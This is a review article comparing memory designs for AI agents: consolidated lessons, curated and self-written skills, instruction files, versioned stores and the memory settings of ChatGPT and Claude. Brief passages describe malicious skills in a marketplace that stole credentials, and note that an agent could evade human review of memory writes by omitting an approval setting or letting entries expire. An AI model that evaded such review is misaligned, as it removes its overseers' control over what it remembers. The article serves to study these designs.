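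A lesson can also lose the conditions under which it applies. This happened in ALFWorld to the top-rated lesson of ExpeL, a system whose lessons gain votes when the model endorses or edits them. The lesson at first explained how to examine one object with the help of another, such as a lamp. After 200 rounds of updates, it only advised the agent to "prioritize actions that directly advance the current subgoal", which an agent would do anyway. Its vote count had still risen from 28 to 99, because each edit added a vote and the edited lesson kept its earlier votes. A reviewer who ranked lessons by votes would therefore have put one of the least useful first.

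The opposite failure is overfitting, in which a lesson keeps details specific to the cases that produced it. When the researchers repeatedly gave the model puzzles from one family, it still solved exact repeats but failed simple variations. In ALFWorld, ACE wrote a rule that a heated mug should go straight into a cabinet, though other tasks of the same type end at a countertop or shelf.

These errors accumulate because each update starts from the text left by the previous one. Zhang and colleagues gave an agent ten good ALFWorld lessons written by GPT-5.4, then had the much weaker GPT-5-nano update them 200 times. Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of 48 test tasks with the original lessons, 22 with the final ones and 19 with no memory. By the end, 21 of the 38 lessons opened with advice to light objects with the desk lamp, which mattered for only eight of the 48 tasks. In a related run, a single update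 merged 50 lessons into one, and Qwen's successes fell from 37 to 24. ACE's developers had seen the same context collapse in Dynamic Cheatsheet. A stronger writer might have preserved the lessons better, so these runs show that a good memory can decay, but not how fast it would decay if a frontier model updated it.

Scores were much higher when the model rewrote its lessons less often. On the 19-puzzle set, GPT-5.4 averaged 70.0% when it wrote its lessons from all the puzzles together and 55.8% when it updated them after each puzzle. In the longer stream, forced updates gave 59.0% when made after every 32 puzzles and 43.2% when made after every puzzle. A developer could therefore limit the damage by having a model write lessons rarely, from many raw records at once, but only if those records are kept.

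### Forgetting how to solve familiar puzzles

The study's abstract and body disagree on its best-known figure. In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues write that GPT-5.4 "fails on 54%" of the same 19 puzzles, which it had previously solved without memory. In the body, 54% is the accuracy that remained, so the failure rate was about 46%. The plotted run ended with ten puzzles solved, and the average accuracy over ten repeats was the 55.8% above.

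Even the corrected figure exaggerates the damage. The researchers chose these 19 puzzles because GPT-5.4 had solved all of them, and it must have solved some by luck, so its score would probably have fallen on a second try even without memory. A second test partly avoids this problem by using 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory in at least half of ten runs. On these, its average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. This 20-point loss is a better estimate of the harm, and most of it came after the first pass.

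### Frontier models in charge of their own memory

GPT-5.4 followed a fixed procedure in these experiments. A stronger agent that manages its own memory might avoid the damage. To test this, the researchers gave four models full control of their memory in OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, including the ability to inspect, revise and delete anything they had stored. Each model ran at its maximum reasoning effort. The table gives the percentage of 50 test puzzles solved.

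| Model | No memory | Peak | Updates at the peak | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 32 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 64 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 64 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 128 | 18 |

All four models improved and then declined. Zhang and colleagues describe every model as falling to or below its score without memory, but Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above that score. Banning all memory would have lowered its score at every stage they report. GPT-5.5 solved one more puzzle at its peak than it had without memory, and five fewer at the end.

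The size of the decline is hard to judge because the researchers identified each peak after the fact, and the highest of several noisy scores will usually exceed the last one even if nothing has changed. The same problem affects their wider survey of seven memory systems, including Mem0 and Letta, in which every system fell from its peak in at least one setting. Drops of 10 to 22 points in all four frontier models are unlikely to be due to chance alone. But this experiment didn't test agents that could only add notes or read a log, so it cannot show that the freedom to rewrite caused the decline. It does suggest that freezing an agent's memory at the right moment could help, much as a fixed playbook helped ACE, if the developer used a separate set of test tasks to choose that moment.

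### Records and lessons on AppWorld and ALFWorld

The researchers also compared records of past attempts with four kinds of written lessons on established benchmarks. Two came from versions of ACE, one of which had access to correct answers, and the others came from Agent Workflow Memory and Dynamic Cheatsheet. The researchers tested the full set of records, random selections of 16, 32 or 64, and two versions in which a model chose which records to keep. The table gives success rates as percentages.

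| Benchmark and model | No memory | All records | Best set of records | Best written lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B | 66 | 73 | 73 | 76 (ACE with correct answers) |
| AppWorld, GPT-5-mini | 14 | 23 | 23 | 19 (Agent Workflow Memory) |
| AppWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 52 | 59 | 64 | 57 (ACE with correct answers) |
| AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 66 | 70 | 74 (ACE without answers) |
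| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 54 | 90 | 92 | 85 (ACE with correct answers) |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5-mini | 52 | 81 | 81 | 60 (ACE without answers) |
| ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79 | 92 | 92 | 83 (ACE with correct answers) |

On AppWorld, neither approach was clearly better. Written lessons scored higher with two of the four models, and the margins were small for a test of 100 tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with ACE's lessons when ACE had no access to the correct answers and 60% when it did, which suggests that chance affects these scores considerably. On ALFWorld, records scored higher with all three models. In four repeats with GPT-5.4-mini, the full set averaged 91.1%, and ACE without access to the correct answers averaged 75.3%.

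Language models had already processed these records, so they differ somewhat from the raw logs that a harness would keep. For AppWorld, a model had condensed each attempt into a prose summary. For ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 had turned each attempt into a description, a tidied record and a set of guidelines. The comparison is therefore between accounts of single attempts and lessons that combine many attempts. It supports leaving earlier entries alone, but a rule that let only the harness write would exclude the summaries unless a separate process produced them. GPT-5.4-mini got its best AppWorld score, 64%, when a model went through the records in batches and chose which to keep or delete, so pruning helped here too.

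### From faulty lessons to a ban on writing

The main ablation forced GPT-5.4 to update its lessons after every puzzle, even when it had learned nothing worth adding, which a sensible agent would not do. This compulsion may explain some of the harm, but the free-mode runs suggest that it doesn't explain all of it. With updates after every puzzle, the version that could add and delete ended at 60.0%, compared with 49.0% for full access. With updates after every eight puzzles, the scores were 64.0% and 39.8%.

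Agents in free mode often kept their raw episodes anyway. They consolidated 18.5% of their examples when they saw eight at a time and 46% when they saw 32. If an agent with every permission already uses its memory much like a log, it would lose little from a write restriction. But leaving the choice to the agent does not reliably protect accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract that free mode doubled the accuracy of forced mode, but their repeated runs show no consistent difference. After 400 puzzles, free mode led by 5.8 points with updates after every puzzle and trailed by 8.0 with updates after every eight and by 3.6 with updates after every 32.

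Some of the harm also occurs when the model reads its memory. The researchers used GEPA, an automatic method for improving prompts, on an agent whose lessons had already deteriorated, and accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The resulting prompt instructed the model to treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint and to ignore it when the examples suggested a different one. A developer can add such a warning without changing who may write to the memory.

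The researchers acknowledge that if an agent keeps everything, its raw history grows without limit, and it eventually needs some form of abstraction. *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026), a survey of memory methods, warns that a system that only writes and retrieves "gradually degrades into a store of historical noise". The experiments on ARC-AGI Stream placed the whole memory in the model's context, where growth is most harmful. GrepMem and ReFind avoid this by searching a log that stays outside the context window.

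Zhang and colleagues argue that long contexts did not cause the decline they observed. When they increased the number of irrelevant, unsolved puzzles in the prompt from 400 to 3,200, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by only 3.6 points, from 28.2% to 24.6%. But the model scored 38.6% without memory in the main experiment, so if the test puzzles were the same, the first 400 irrelevant puzzles had already lowered its accuracy by about ten points. In a similar test with 400 solved puzzles, the model scored 43.4%, far below the 76.6% for raw episodes in the ablation, and the paper does not explain the difference. The benefit of pasting a long log into the context may therefore depend heavily on what the log contains.

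Nobody appears to have published a direct rebuttal or an independent replication of the ablation. Other work gives examples of successful rewriting. *Use and Disuse* (2026) follows two memories in ALFWorld through repeated consolidation. A lesson about using a desk lamp gained support from different objects and became more general, while the details of an ordinary errand with a remote control faded. The agent also revised its explanation for some early failures, in which it had run out of moves while looking for an apple and a potato. After later searches succeeded, it attributed those failures to the number of moves searching takes. An agent that could only add notes could record the new explanation, but the old one would remain beside it. These are selected cases from a single run, so they show that useful revision is possible but not how often it happens.

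*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) tested individual lessons more systematically. After each episode, the agent wrote a rule or reminder. The researchers then compared its performance with and without that text on four groups of tasks: the original task, similar tasks where the lesson should help, tasks that looked similar but needed a different approach, and tasks the agent had already solved. Many lessons helped on the similar tasks but hurt on the lookalikes. Broad lessons did the most harm, and narrowing their scope fixed many of the lessons that both helped and hurt. Narrowing a lesson is an edit, so a ban on all memory changes would prevent these fixes as well as the harm. An agent that could add and delete entries but not edit them could still narrow a lesson by deleting it and adding a narrower version.

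### Updates that can be undone

Databases have long handled a similar problem with transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect completely or not at all and can be undone if something fails. Several groups have applied the idea to agent memory. In *ChronoMem* (2026), every write adds an event to an unalterable log and saves a new version of the whole memory. A user can ask in ordinary language to return to an earlier version. The agent can therefore revise its working memory freely without destroying the evidence of what it replaced.

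Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions*, divide memory into accepted facts, claims awaiting confirmation, and a history of replaced facts and rejected claims. The model chooses one of five actions for each new piece of information:

| Action | The new claim | The existing fact |
|---|---|---|
| Append | Accepted | Unchanged |
| Revise | Accepted | Moved to history |
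| Ignore | Discarded | Unchanged |
| Reject | Kept in history as rejected | Unchanged |
| Defer | Kept as unconfirmed | Unchanged |

Ordinary code then carries out the action. In James's case, the model would choose "revise". The agent would see "ex-boyfriend" among the accepted facts, and "boyfriend" would move to the history. If a friend hinted at a break-up, "defer" would keep the hint without changing the accepted fact.

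In the ARC-AGI Stream ablation, deletion presumably helped because it removed the bad lesson from the model's context. If the agent could instead mark a lesson as hidden, a filter on reading would also keep it out of the context, and the log would still hold it for an auditor. No published experiment has measured whether this recovers the gain from deletion.

A model can still choose the wrong update even when old facts are preserved. Xiao and colleagues trained a model based on Llama-3.1-8B to choose among the five actions. During training, code carried out each action on the same starting memory, and the model learned to prefer the actions whose results came closest to the correct memory. On 542 test cases, it produced exactly the right memory 66.4% of the time, compared with 63.5% for an adapted version of MemGPT and 54.8% for one of Mem0. About a quarter of the facts it recorded as accepted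 should not have been. Every system they tested became less accurate over 200 successive updates. More accurate memory also had little effect on answers. Their model scored 78.8 on a measure of answer quality and Mem0 scored 78.4, while Mem0 did slightly better on questions that depended on updated facts. A larger model might choose more reliably than the small one tested here.

Other designs check a change before it takes effect. *MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) checks that an update's source supports it, and saves snapshots from which the system can restore the memory after a fault. In the paper's audit, the check accepted all 60 supported updates and rejected all 179 deliberately difficult false ones. *MemTX* (2026) separates storing a claim from accepting it as a belief. A belief must pass through several stages before the agent may take an irreversible action based on it. If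 a belief proves false, the system also repairs the entries that depend on it.

A check for unsupported claims would miss much of the damage on ARC-AGI Stream, where a lesson could become harmful by losing the condition that limited it. Omissions were also the most common error in *TRUSTMEM* (2026), which trains a model to consolidate its memory and verifies each step. A judge model found major omissions in 8.08% of updates, distorted facts in 0.14% and invented facts in 0.01%, the lowest rates among the methods compared. If major omissions occurred independently in 8.08% of updates, more than half of all memories would have had at least one after nine updates. A checker can detect an omission only by comparing the new text with the material it replaced, so even a system that lets agents rewrite their lessons needs a copy of the old ones that the rewrite cannot change.

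## Instructions written by people and by agents

The most direct evidence on human-curated stores, which an agent can read but not change, comes from skills and from the instruction files that programmers keep in their code repositories. Both people and models write these texts for agents, so researchers can give the same agent a human-written or model-written version and compare the results.

### Curated skills on SkillsBench

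In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 87 tasks in eight fields, from natural science to office work. They estimate that most would take a human specialist one to four hours. Each task comes with one or more skills, which are folders containing a file of instructions and sometimes scripts or reference material. The agent first sees only the name and a short description of each skill, then opens the ones it judges useful.

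Contributors took the skills from public repositories or drew on their own expertise. Each skill had to apply to a whole class of problems, and automatic checks rejected any that gave away the answer to the test task. The screening for model-written text covered the task instructions. People therefore selected and checked each curated skill, but may not have written it entirely by hand.

The researchers ran each task three times with the skills and three times without, for each of 18 combinations of model and harness. They used ordinary test code rather than a language model to check whether each run passed. Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

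The largest gains came on tasks that depend on specialist knowledge. In one task, agents had to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without skills, they improvised a statistical method and passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill that specified the probability distribution the US Geological Survey uses for flood frequency and the function calls for fitting it, they passed 68.5% of the time. Gains averaged 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics, where models' training presumably already covers more of the required knowledge. On 13 of the 87 tasks, skills lowered the pass rate, in some cases by leading the agent to use a more elaborate method than the task needed.

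An ordinary user should expect smaller gains, because reviewers rejected tasks that were no easier with skills and chose skills from the top quarter on a quality scale. The chosen skills averaged 10.1 points out of 12, compared with 6.2 for publicly available skills.

### Skills that agents write before they start work

For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also tested skills that the agent wrote for itself. The table gives pass rates as percentages.

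| Harness and model | No skills | Self-generated skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Self-generated skills lowered the agents' scores by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with having no skills, while curated skills raised them by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Some self-generated runs are missing, but never more than eight out of 261, which could account for at most about three points of the drop.

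A first agent read the task, inspected its files and wrote skills using Anthropic's guide to skill writing, under instructions not to solve the task. A second agent then attempted the task with only those skills available and none of the first agent's reasoning in its context.

The researchers examined a few runs, chosen for their extreme results, to find out what went wrong. In 10 of 12 audited runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the second agent never listed, opened or mentioned the skills. With Claude Code, both stages shared a single run, and writing the skills sometimes used up the effort needed for the task. In one such case, the first agent produced a correct file but saved it in a temporary folder because it was not supposed to solve the task. The run ended before the second agent delivered anything.

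Skills that the second agent did use could contain mistakes stated as fact. One task required the mass of a scanned object. The self-generated skill stated that the measurements were in millimetres and included a script to convert them, which made the answer wrong by a factor of a thousand. The curated skill for the same task included a warning against this assumption. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, which weakens the example. The clearest success for a self-generated skill was also suspect, because its author had worked in the same environment as the test and had listed the exact page elements that the test would check.

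The audit does not fully explain the results. An agent that doesn't open its skills should perform about as well as it would without them, yet Codex and Gemini CLI, whose agents usually ignored theirs, had the largest losses. The harm was much smaller in other versions of the test. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent skills, quotes earlier SkillsBench results in which self-generated skills lowered the pass rate by only 1.3 points. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar condition with the newer GPT-6 Luna in *Skill∞*, and the pass rate fell from 45.5% to 42.9%.

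It is therefore uncertain how much harm self-generated skills do, but none of these tests found that they help. Getting agents to open the skills does not solve the problem. In *FinSkillBench* (2026), a set of investment-management tasks, agents loaded their self-generated skills in 97.7% of runs, excluding the model Phi-4. The skills still rarely made answers more accurate, and agents used more context and turns with them.

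These agents had no experience to draw on when they wrote their skills. A skill written in advance can contain only what the model already knows or can learn from the task files, and a second copy of the same model has access to all of that. The results are a good reason not to ask an agent to write its own skills before it starts, but they are weak evidence about memory that an agent builds from its work.

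### MUSE-Autoskill: skills written after a success

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE-Autoskill*, tested skills that agents wrote after attempting a task. Each agent first worked through 75 SkillsBench tasks without skills. When an attempt produced something usable, the agent turned the record of that attempt into a skill. The researchers ran the agent on the same task five more times with that skill available. They also used SkillLearnBench, which has 100 instances across 20 kinds of task. All the agents ran on GPT-5.5. The table gives average scores as percentages.

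| Benchmark | Agent | No skills | Human skills | Self-created skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | Codex | 44.8 | 57.6 | 47.5 |
| SkillsBench | Claude Code | 42.4 | 56.2 | 44.3 |
| SkillsBench | MUSE-Autoskill | 47.0 | 59.7 | 53.4 |
| SkillLearnBench | Codex | 39 | 68 | 40 |
| SkillLearnBench | Claude Code | 33 | 63 | 37 |
| SkillLearnBench | MUSE-Autoskill | 43 | 72 | 48 |

Self-created skills helped every agent on both benchmarks, so experience appears to make a difference. Agents still scored 6 to 12 points lower with them than with human-written skills on SkillsBench, and 24 to 28 points lower on SkillLearnBench.

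The published averages show where the gap on SkillsBench comes from. MUSE-Autoskill, the researchers' own agent, produced usable skills for 47 of the 75 tasks, and the other 28 counted as zero. On the 47 tasks it averaged 74.92% without skills. If *u* is its average without skills on the other 28, then

(47 × 74.92 + 28 × *u*) / 75 = 46.95

and *u* comes out at almost exactly zero. The agent had written skills only for tasks that it could already solve some of the time. The same calculation for human skills gives about 23.6% on those 28 tasks, because people had supplied knowledge that the agent could not have got from its own failures.

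On the 47 tasks with skills of both kinds, self-created skills scored 85.2% and human-written ones 81.2%. An agent that used its own skills on those tasks and human-written skills on the remaining 28 would score about 62.2% overall, 2.5 points more than with human-written skills alone. This is a rough estimate of how much banning self-created skills would lower the score in this test if the agent had a good human-written collection.

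Even 2.5 points may be too high for ordinary work, because the agent reused each skill on the same task that had produced it. One task was to build a controller that keeps a car at a safe distance. The agent succeeded in two of five runs without a skill, and in every run with its own skill, which recorded the control equation, tuning advice and the file format that the test requires. A searchable log of a successful run might have helped just as much, but the main comparison did not include one.

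Lin and colleagues also gave MUSE-Autoskill's skills to Hermes, an agent that had no part in writing them. Hermes scored 37.2% without skills, 48.0% with human-written skills and 51.9% with MUSE-Autoskill's. As in SkillOS, an agent can benefit from machine-written skills without being able to write its own. But Hermes gained nothing overall from skills that Codex had written, so the benefit depends on which agent writes them.

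Self-created skills can also save computation. MUSE-Autoskill typically used 364,000 tokens to write a skill. A run on one of the 47 tasks then took 499,000 tokens, compared with 579,000 without skills and 638,000 with human-written ones. At those rates, creating a skill saves tokens overall after about five uses compared with having none, or three compared with using a human-written skill. Codex, however, used more tokens per run with self-created skills (922,000) than without skills (325,000), although the runs with skills finished in less than half the time.

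### Skill∞: revising skills against known answers

In Skill∞, one agent improves the skills that another agent uses. It starts from a skill with no specific advice, watches how the other agent performs with it on training tasks, and writes up to four revised versions. It tests each revision and submits it to a separate reviewing agent before choosing which to keep. This procedure is itself a skill, which the first agent had already improved in the same way. Tao and colleagues tested the results on 83 SkillsBench tasks, with GPT-6 Luna in every role.

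| Source of the skills | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Written by the agent before the task | 42.9 |
| No skills | 45.5 |
| Anthropic's skill-writing guide | 48.0 |
| SkillEvolver, an earlier optimizer | 54.5 |
| Skill∞ with its original procedure | 55.9 |
| Human-curated | 56.4 |
| Skill∞ with its improved procedure | 60.7 |

This is the strongest published result favoring machine-written skills over human-curated ones, but the optimizing agent has unusually good feedback. Automatic tests score every attempt, and the original procedure also tells the agent to read the test code for the training tasks and consult their reference solutions when needed.

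In a task that involved exporting parts of a three-dimensional scene, the task agent failed every test run with the starting skill. In training, its individual parts passed but its merged files did not. The optimizing agent looked at the program that had generated the correct answers and found how it assigned each part to a group and which coordinates it used. It added those rules to the skill, along with a script that applied them, and the task agent then passed all five test runs.

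An agent working for a user rarely has anything comparable. When a user asks for files to be exported, for example, nobody has done the task yet, so there is no answer program to consult. A coding agent in a repository with thorough tests comes closest. Tao and colleagues limit their method to fields where automatic tests can compute rewards reliably.

However, a developer could run the optimizer before release on tasks with known answers and ship the finished skills as read-only files, as with ACE's fixed playbook. The researchers recommend that people review the skills before deployment, because an agent may activate one without asking its user. Skill∞ is therefore better evidence that machines can write good skills under supervision than that an agent needs write access while it works.

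The comparison with people is also uneven. SkillsBench's contributors wrote skills for a general class of problems and could not tune them to the tests, while Skill∞ revised its skills against tests on related training tasks. Human-curated skills still did better in cybersecurity, natural science and finance. Skill∞ led by 4.3 points overall in the main experiment, but most of that lead came from five mathematics tasks, on which it scored 92% and human-curated skills scored 40%. Without those tasks, the lead was 1.2 points. When the researchers switched to GPT-5.6 Luna, Skill∞ led by 5.3 points and the mathematics tasks made little difference, so the lead is probably real.

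### Instruction files in code repositories

Programmers often give coding agents a file of project instructions, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of each session. The file may cover how to run the tests, how the code is laid out and what style rules to follow. Many coding agents can also generate such a file by reading the repository.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compared instruction files written by developers with files written by models. Its 138 tasks were built from past changes to 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had committed an instruction file. Each of four models attempted every task once with the developers' file, once with a model-written file and once with neither. On average, the success rate was 2.4 percentage points higher with the developers' file than with neither, and 2 points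 lower with a model-written file. Neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.21 and p = 0.37), but the difference between the two kinds of file was (p = 0.038). The paper's introduction gives that difference as 7%, more than the 4.4 points these averages imply.

Both kinds of file made the agents more expensive to run. The table gives the average cost per task in US dollars.

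| Model | No file | Model-written file | Developer-written file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 1.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Across the four models, the increase averages about 23% for model-written files and 19% for developer-written ones. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the agents followed the instructions and so explored the code and ran tests more thoroughly. General descriptions of the repository did not help.

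In contrast, *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found that with an instruction file, the median time to complete a task fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds and the median number of output tokens fell by 17%. The effect may depend on whether the file contains information that saves the agent work. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, describes a repository whose file includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With that warning in its context, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per task, down from 3.7, and finished in about 23% less time. Only five tasks came from that repository, so the saving could be due to chance.

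Khatri found no measurable effect on correctness. Claude Code solved 53.3% of attempts without a file and 55.6% with one, while Codex solved 58.8% without and 56.9% with. The experiment covered only 17 tasks, and Khatri calculated that it would have detected a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. His inspection of near misses, in which the agent failed only a few tests, is more informative. The agents had made design or coding mistakes that no fact about the repository would have prevented. In one case, the agent built an entire optimization but introduced a bug.

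Instruction files help much less than the curated skills on SkillsBench, partly because an agent can discover most facts about a repository by reading its code. It cannot learn from a table of river levels which statistical method a government agency prefers, so a person's time is better spent writing down that kind of knowledge. These studies may also underestimate the value of instruction files, because tests of whether code works don't measure whether it follows the project's conventions, which people often write these files to explain.

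The model-written files had the same limitation as SkillsBench's self-generated skills, because the model wrote them by reading the repository, before attempting any of the tasks. None of the three studies tested a file that an agent had corrected after making mistakes in the repository.

### How much work curation takes

Good data on the hours people spend writing and maintaining these stores is scarce. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) describes skills written by experts as precise but slow to produce and maintain, but it doesn't measure the time they take. The maintainers of SkillsBench accepted 87 of 400 submitted tasks, and every submission that passed the automatic checks received at least one 30-minute review, so the accepted tasks alone took at least 43.5 hours to review. That figure covers the tests and data as well as the skills, and it leaves out the time contributors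 spent writing.

Instruction files are short. The developer-written files in the study by Gloaguen and colleagues averaged 641 words, which a person can read in about three minutes, and the median public skill file is about 1,200 tokens long. Writing them takes time mainly because the writer has to work out what to say and check that it is right.

*From Registry to Repository* (2026) examined skills in 5,876 GitHub repositories and found that people add to skill files more than they remove from them, so the files tend to grow. On SkillsBench, the shorter skill files gave gains of 19 to 21.5 points, longer ones gave 14.5, and the longest gave 0.7. The last group had only five tasks, and difficult subjects may need longer files, so length may not be the cause of the smaller gains. Still, these figures suggest that a curator needs to prune skill files as well as add to them.

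Letting a model prune instructions is risky. In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged*, Xu and Wu (2026) shortened curated skills for 40 SkillsBench tasks. The smaller of the two models tested succeeded less often when a language model had shortened the skills, but not when an ordinary program had. Neither method made the agent cheaper to run, because a skill is a small part of the text the agent processes.

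People can divide the work of writing skills by sharing them. Li and colleagues counted about two million skills in public collections, up from 37,000 in a January 2026 count. But a store that anyone can contribute to needs its own checks. Jiang and colleagues describe an attack in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills entered a major marketplace and stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. A rule that only people may write to an agent's memory offers little protection unless it also specifies which people.

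### Letting the agent propose and a person approve

Another way to reduce the labour is to let the agent draft entries and have people only approve or reject them. *memorywire* (2026) specifies a standard format for this. When an agent proposes a change, the software shows a reviewer how the memory would differ from its current state, and the change takes effect only if the reviewer approves it. The process covers adding, forgetting and merging entries, and works with several kinds of memory store.

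In James's case, the agent would propose replacing "Boyfriend named James" with "Ex-boyfriend named James", and the user could approve the change in a few seconds. The user is the best reviewer here because nobody knows the facts better. After that short delay, the memory store would be the same as if the agent had edited it directly.

The format does not restrict writes by itself. In the published example, the agent's own request includes the setting that calls for approval. An agent that could omit the setting could avoid review, so the harness would have to apply it to every write. By default, old entries also expire without approval. If the agent can choose expiry dates, it could remove an entry by letting it expire, so a developer would need to prevent that too.

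Reviewing a proposed skill is harder than reviewing a fact about oneself. A reviewer who did not know the units of the scanned object would have had no reason to question the skill that assumed millimetres. An organization could instead test each proposal by running the agent with and without the new entry, as SkillsBench does, but small effects take many tasks to detect. Khatri calculates that an experiment like his would need roughly 120 to 200 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, and few teams have that many tasks ready for a single skill. An effect as large as the flood skill's would show up in a handful of runs, but one of a few points would probably go unnoticed, whether it helped or harmed.

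## What deployed assistants allow, and what their memory costs to run

Developers of everyday assistants rarely require users to approve a memory before it is saved. ChatGPT and Claude both save memories first and let the user correct or delete them afterwards. Both can also rewrite what they have stored. But some of their settings effectively restrict what can be written to memory, and one comes close to an append-only log.

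### Who writes in ChatGPT, Claude and Letta

OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory has changed. At its launch in April 2024, ChatGPT's memory saved entries only during a conversation, and usually only after a strong cue such as "remember". These entries became outdated, so a user who had mentioned being in Singapore might still get recommendations for Singapore restaurants after flying home. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which uses many past conversations to write a description of the user. In 2026, OpenAI began replacing the saved entries with a stronger version of that process, which changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip ends.

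Anthropic moved Claude in the opposite direction. Claude's older memory was a summary of the user's chats that the software updated every 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude now saves short topics during the conversation. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation starts with the new date. Anthropic says that Claude saves the topics, but not whether the model that writes the reply also writes them. If it does, a rule that barred only the acting model from writing to memory would disable Claude's current memory but not ChatGPT's dreaming, although both rewrite what they have stored.

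Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps a folder of notes for each project. Anthropic's documentation lists four kinds: facts about the user, corrections and approved approaches, ongoing work, and places to look for outside information. At the start of each session, the harness loads an index of these notes, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. When the index nears that limit, the harness prompts Claude to merge or drop stale entries. If the index exceeds the limit, the harness returns an error with an instruction to rewrite it.

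Claude Code depends on the agent's ability to rewrite its notes, the operation that lowered accuracy most in the ARC-AGI Stream ablation. It also deletes old transcripts after a retention period but keeps the notes, so someone who wanted to check a doubtful note against its source might find the source gone. The ARC-AGI Stream results support the opposite, keeping the raw record longer than the lessons drawn from it.

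Developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's platform get finer control. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, an agent can read and write a memory store by default, but the developer can make the store read-only, and the file system then rejects writes. Every change creates a version that nobody can alter, except that a developer can remove sensitive content from old versions. The platform keeps versions for 30 days, or longer if they are recent versions of existing entries. A developer can undo a bad edit by writing an earlier version back. Anthropic also offers its own form of dreaming, which consolidates a store into a new one and leaves the original unchanged.

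Letta's agents write and update their own memory through tool calls, and Letta tests models on this. In its test of updating, Letta puts facts in the agent's memory, sends a message that contradicts one of them, and checks whether the agent has changed the entry well enough to answer with the new fact. Unnecessary memory operations lower the score.

The table places each kind of memory on the ladder of permissions.

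| Memory | Who writes | Step on the ladder | Default | How to restrict writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, current memory | A background process; the user can correct it | Rewrite in place, by a process other than the acting model | Off in healthcare and regulated enterprise workspaces | Temporary chats read memory but never write |
| ChatGPT, older saved memories | ChatGPT during a chat, or the user | Agent may add and delete | Users can switch back to it where OpenAI offers the option | Temporary chats, as above |
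| Claude chat memory | Claude during a chat, or the user | Agent may rewrite in place | On for Free, Pro and Max; off for Team and Enterprise | Pausing stops both reading and writing |
| Claude's search of past chats | The software saves the chats | Append-only log written by the harness, though users can delete chats | On for paid plans | Claude only searches |
| Claude Code's own notes | Claude during a session, or the user | Agent may rewrite in place | On in local sessions | A switch turns the notes off, for one project or all |
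| CLAUDE.md instruction files | The user, or Claude when asked | Human-curated store, until the user asks Claude to edit it | Loads wherever a user has created one | A script can block edits |
| Memory stores for developers' agents on Claude | The agent, or the developer | Agent may rewrite in place, with old versions kept | Read and write | Read-only setting for each store |
| Letta | The agent, or the developer | Agent may rewrite in place | Part of the basic design | The developer can supply only search tools |

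Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes a setting that requires a person to approve each new memory entry before it is saved. The closest feature in Claude's chat memory is a notice that appears after Claude has saved a sensitive topic, such as the user's health. Claude saves such topics only for users who have turned that option on. A developer could build an approval step with Anthropic's memory stores by letting the agent write to one store, having a person review the notes, and copying the approved ones to a second store that the agent can only read.

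ChatGPT's temporary chats are an example of read-only memory. Before such a chat begins, the user chooses whether ChatGPT may draw on existing memories. Either way, the chat does not create or update any memories unless the user later saves it as a regular chat, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

ChatGPT also lets users suppress an entry without deleting its source. A user with an ex-partner named James could select "Don't mention this again", and ChatGPT would refer to him less often while the old conversation stayed in the user's history. Some researchers propose similar filters on what an agent reads from memory, in place of deletion. Deleting a fact takes more work, because it may be in a saved memory, a past chat, a file and a connected email account, and the user has to remove it from each.

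Claude's search of past chats is the nearest equivalent to an append-only log. It has a separate switch from memory, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. A paying user can therefore turn memory off and leave search on, and Claude will search saved conversations but keep no notes about them. ReFind did well with a similar arrangement, but Anthropic's search may work differently.

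### Notes kept in ordinary files

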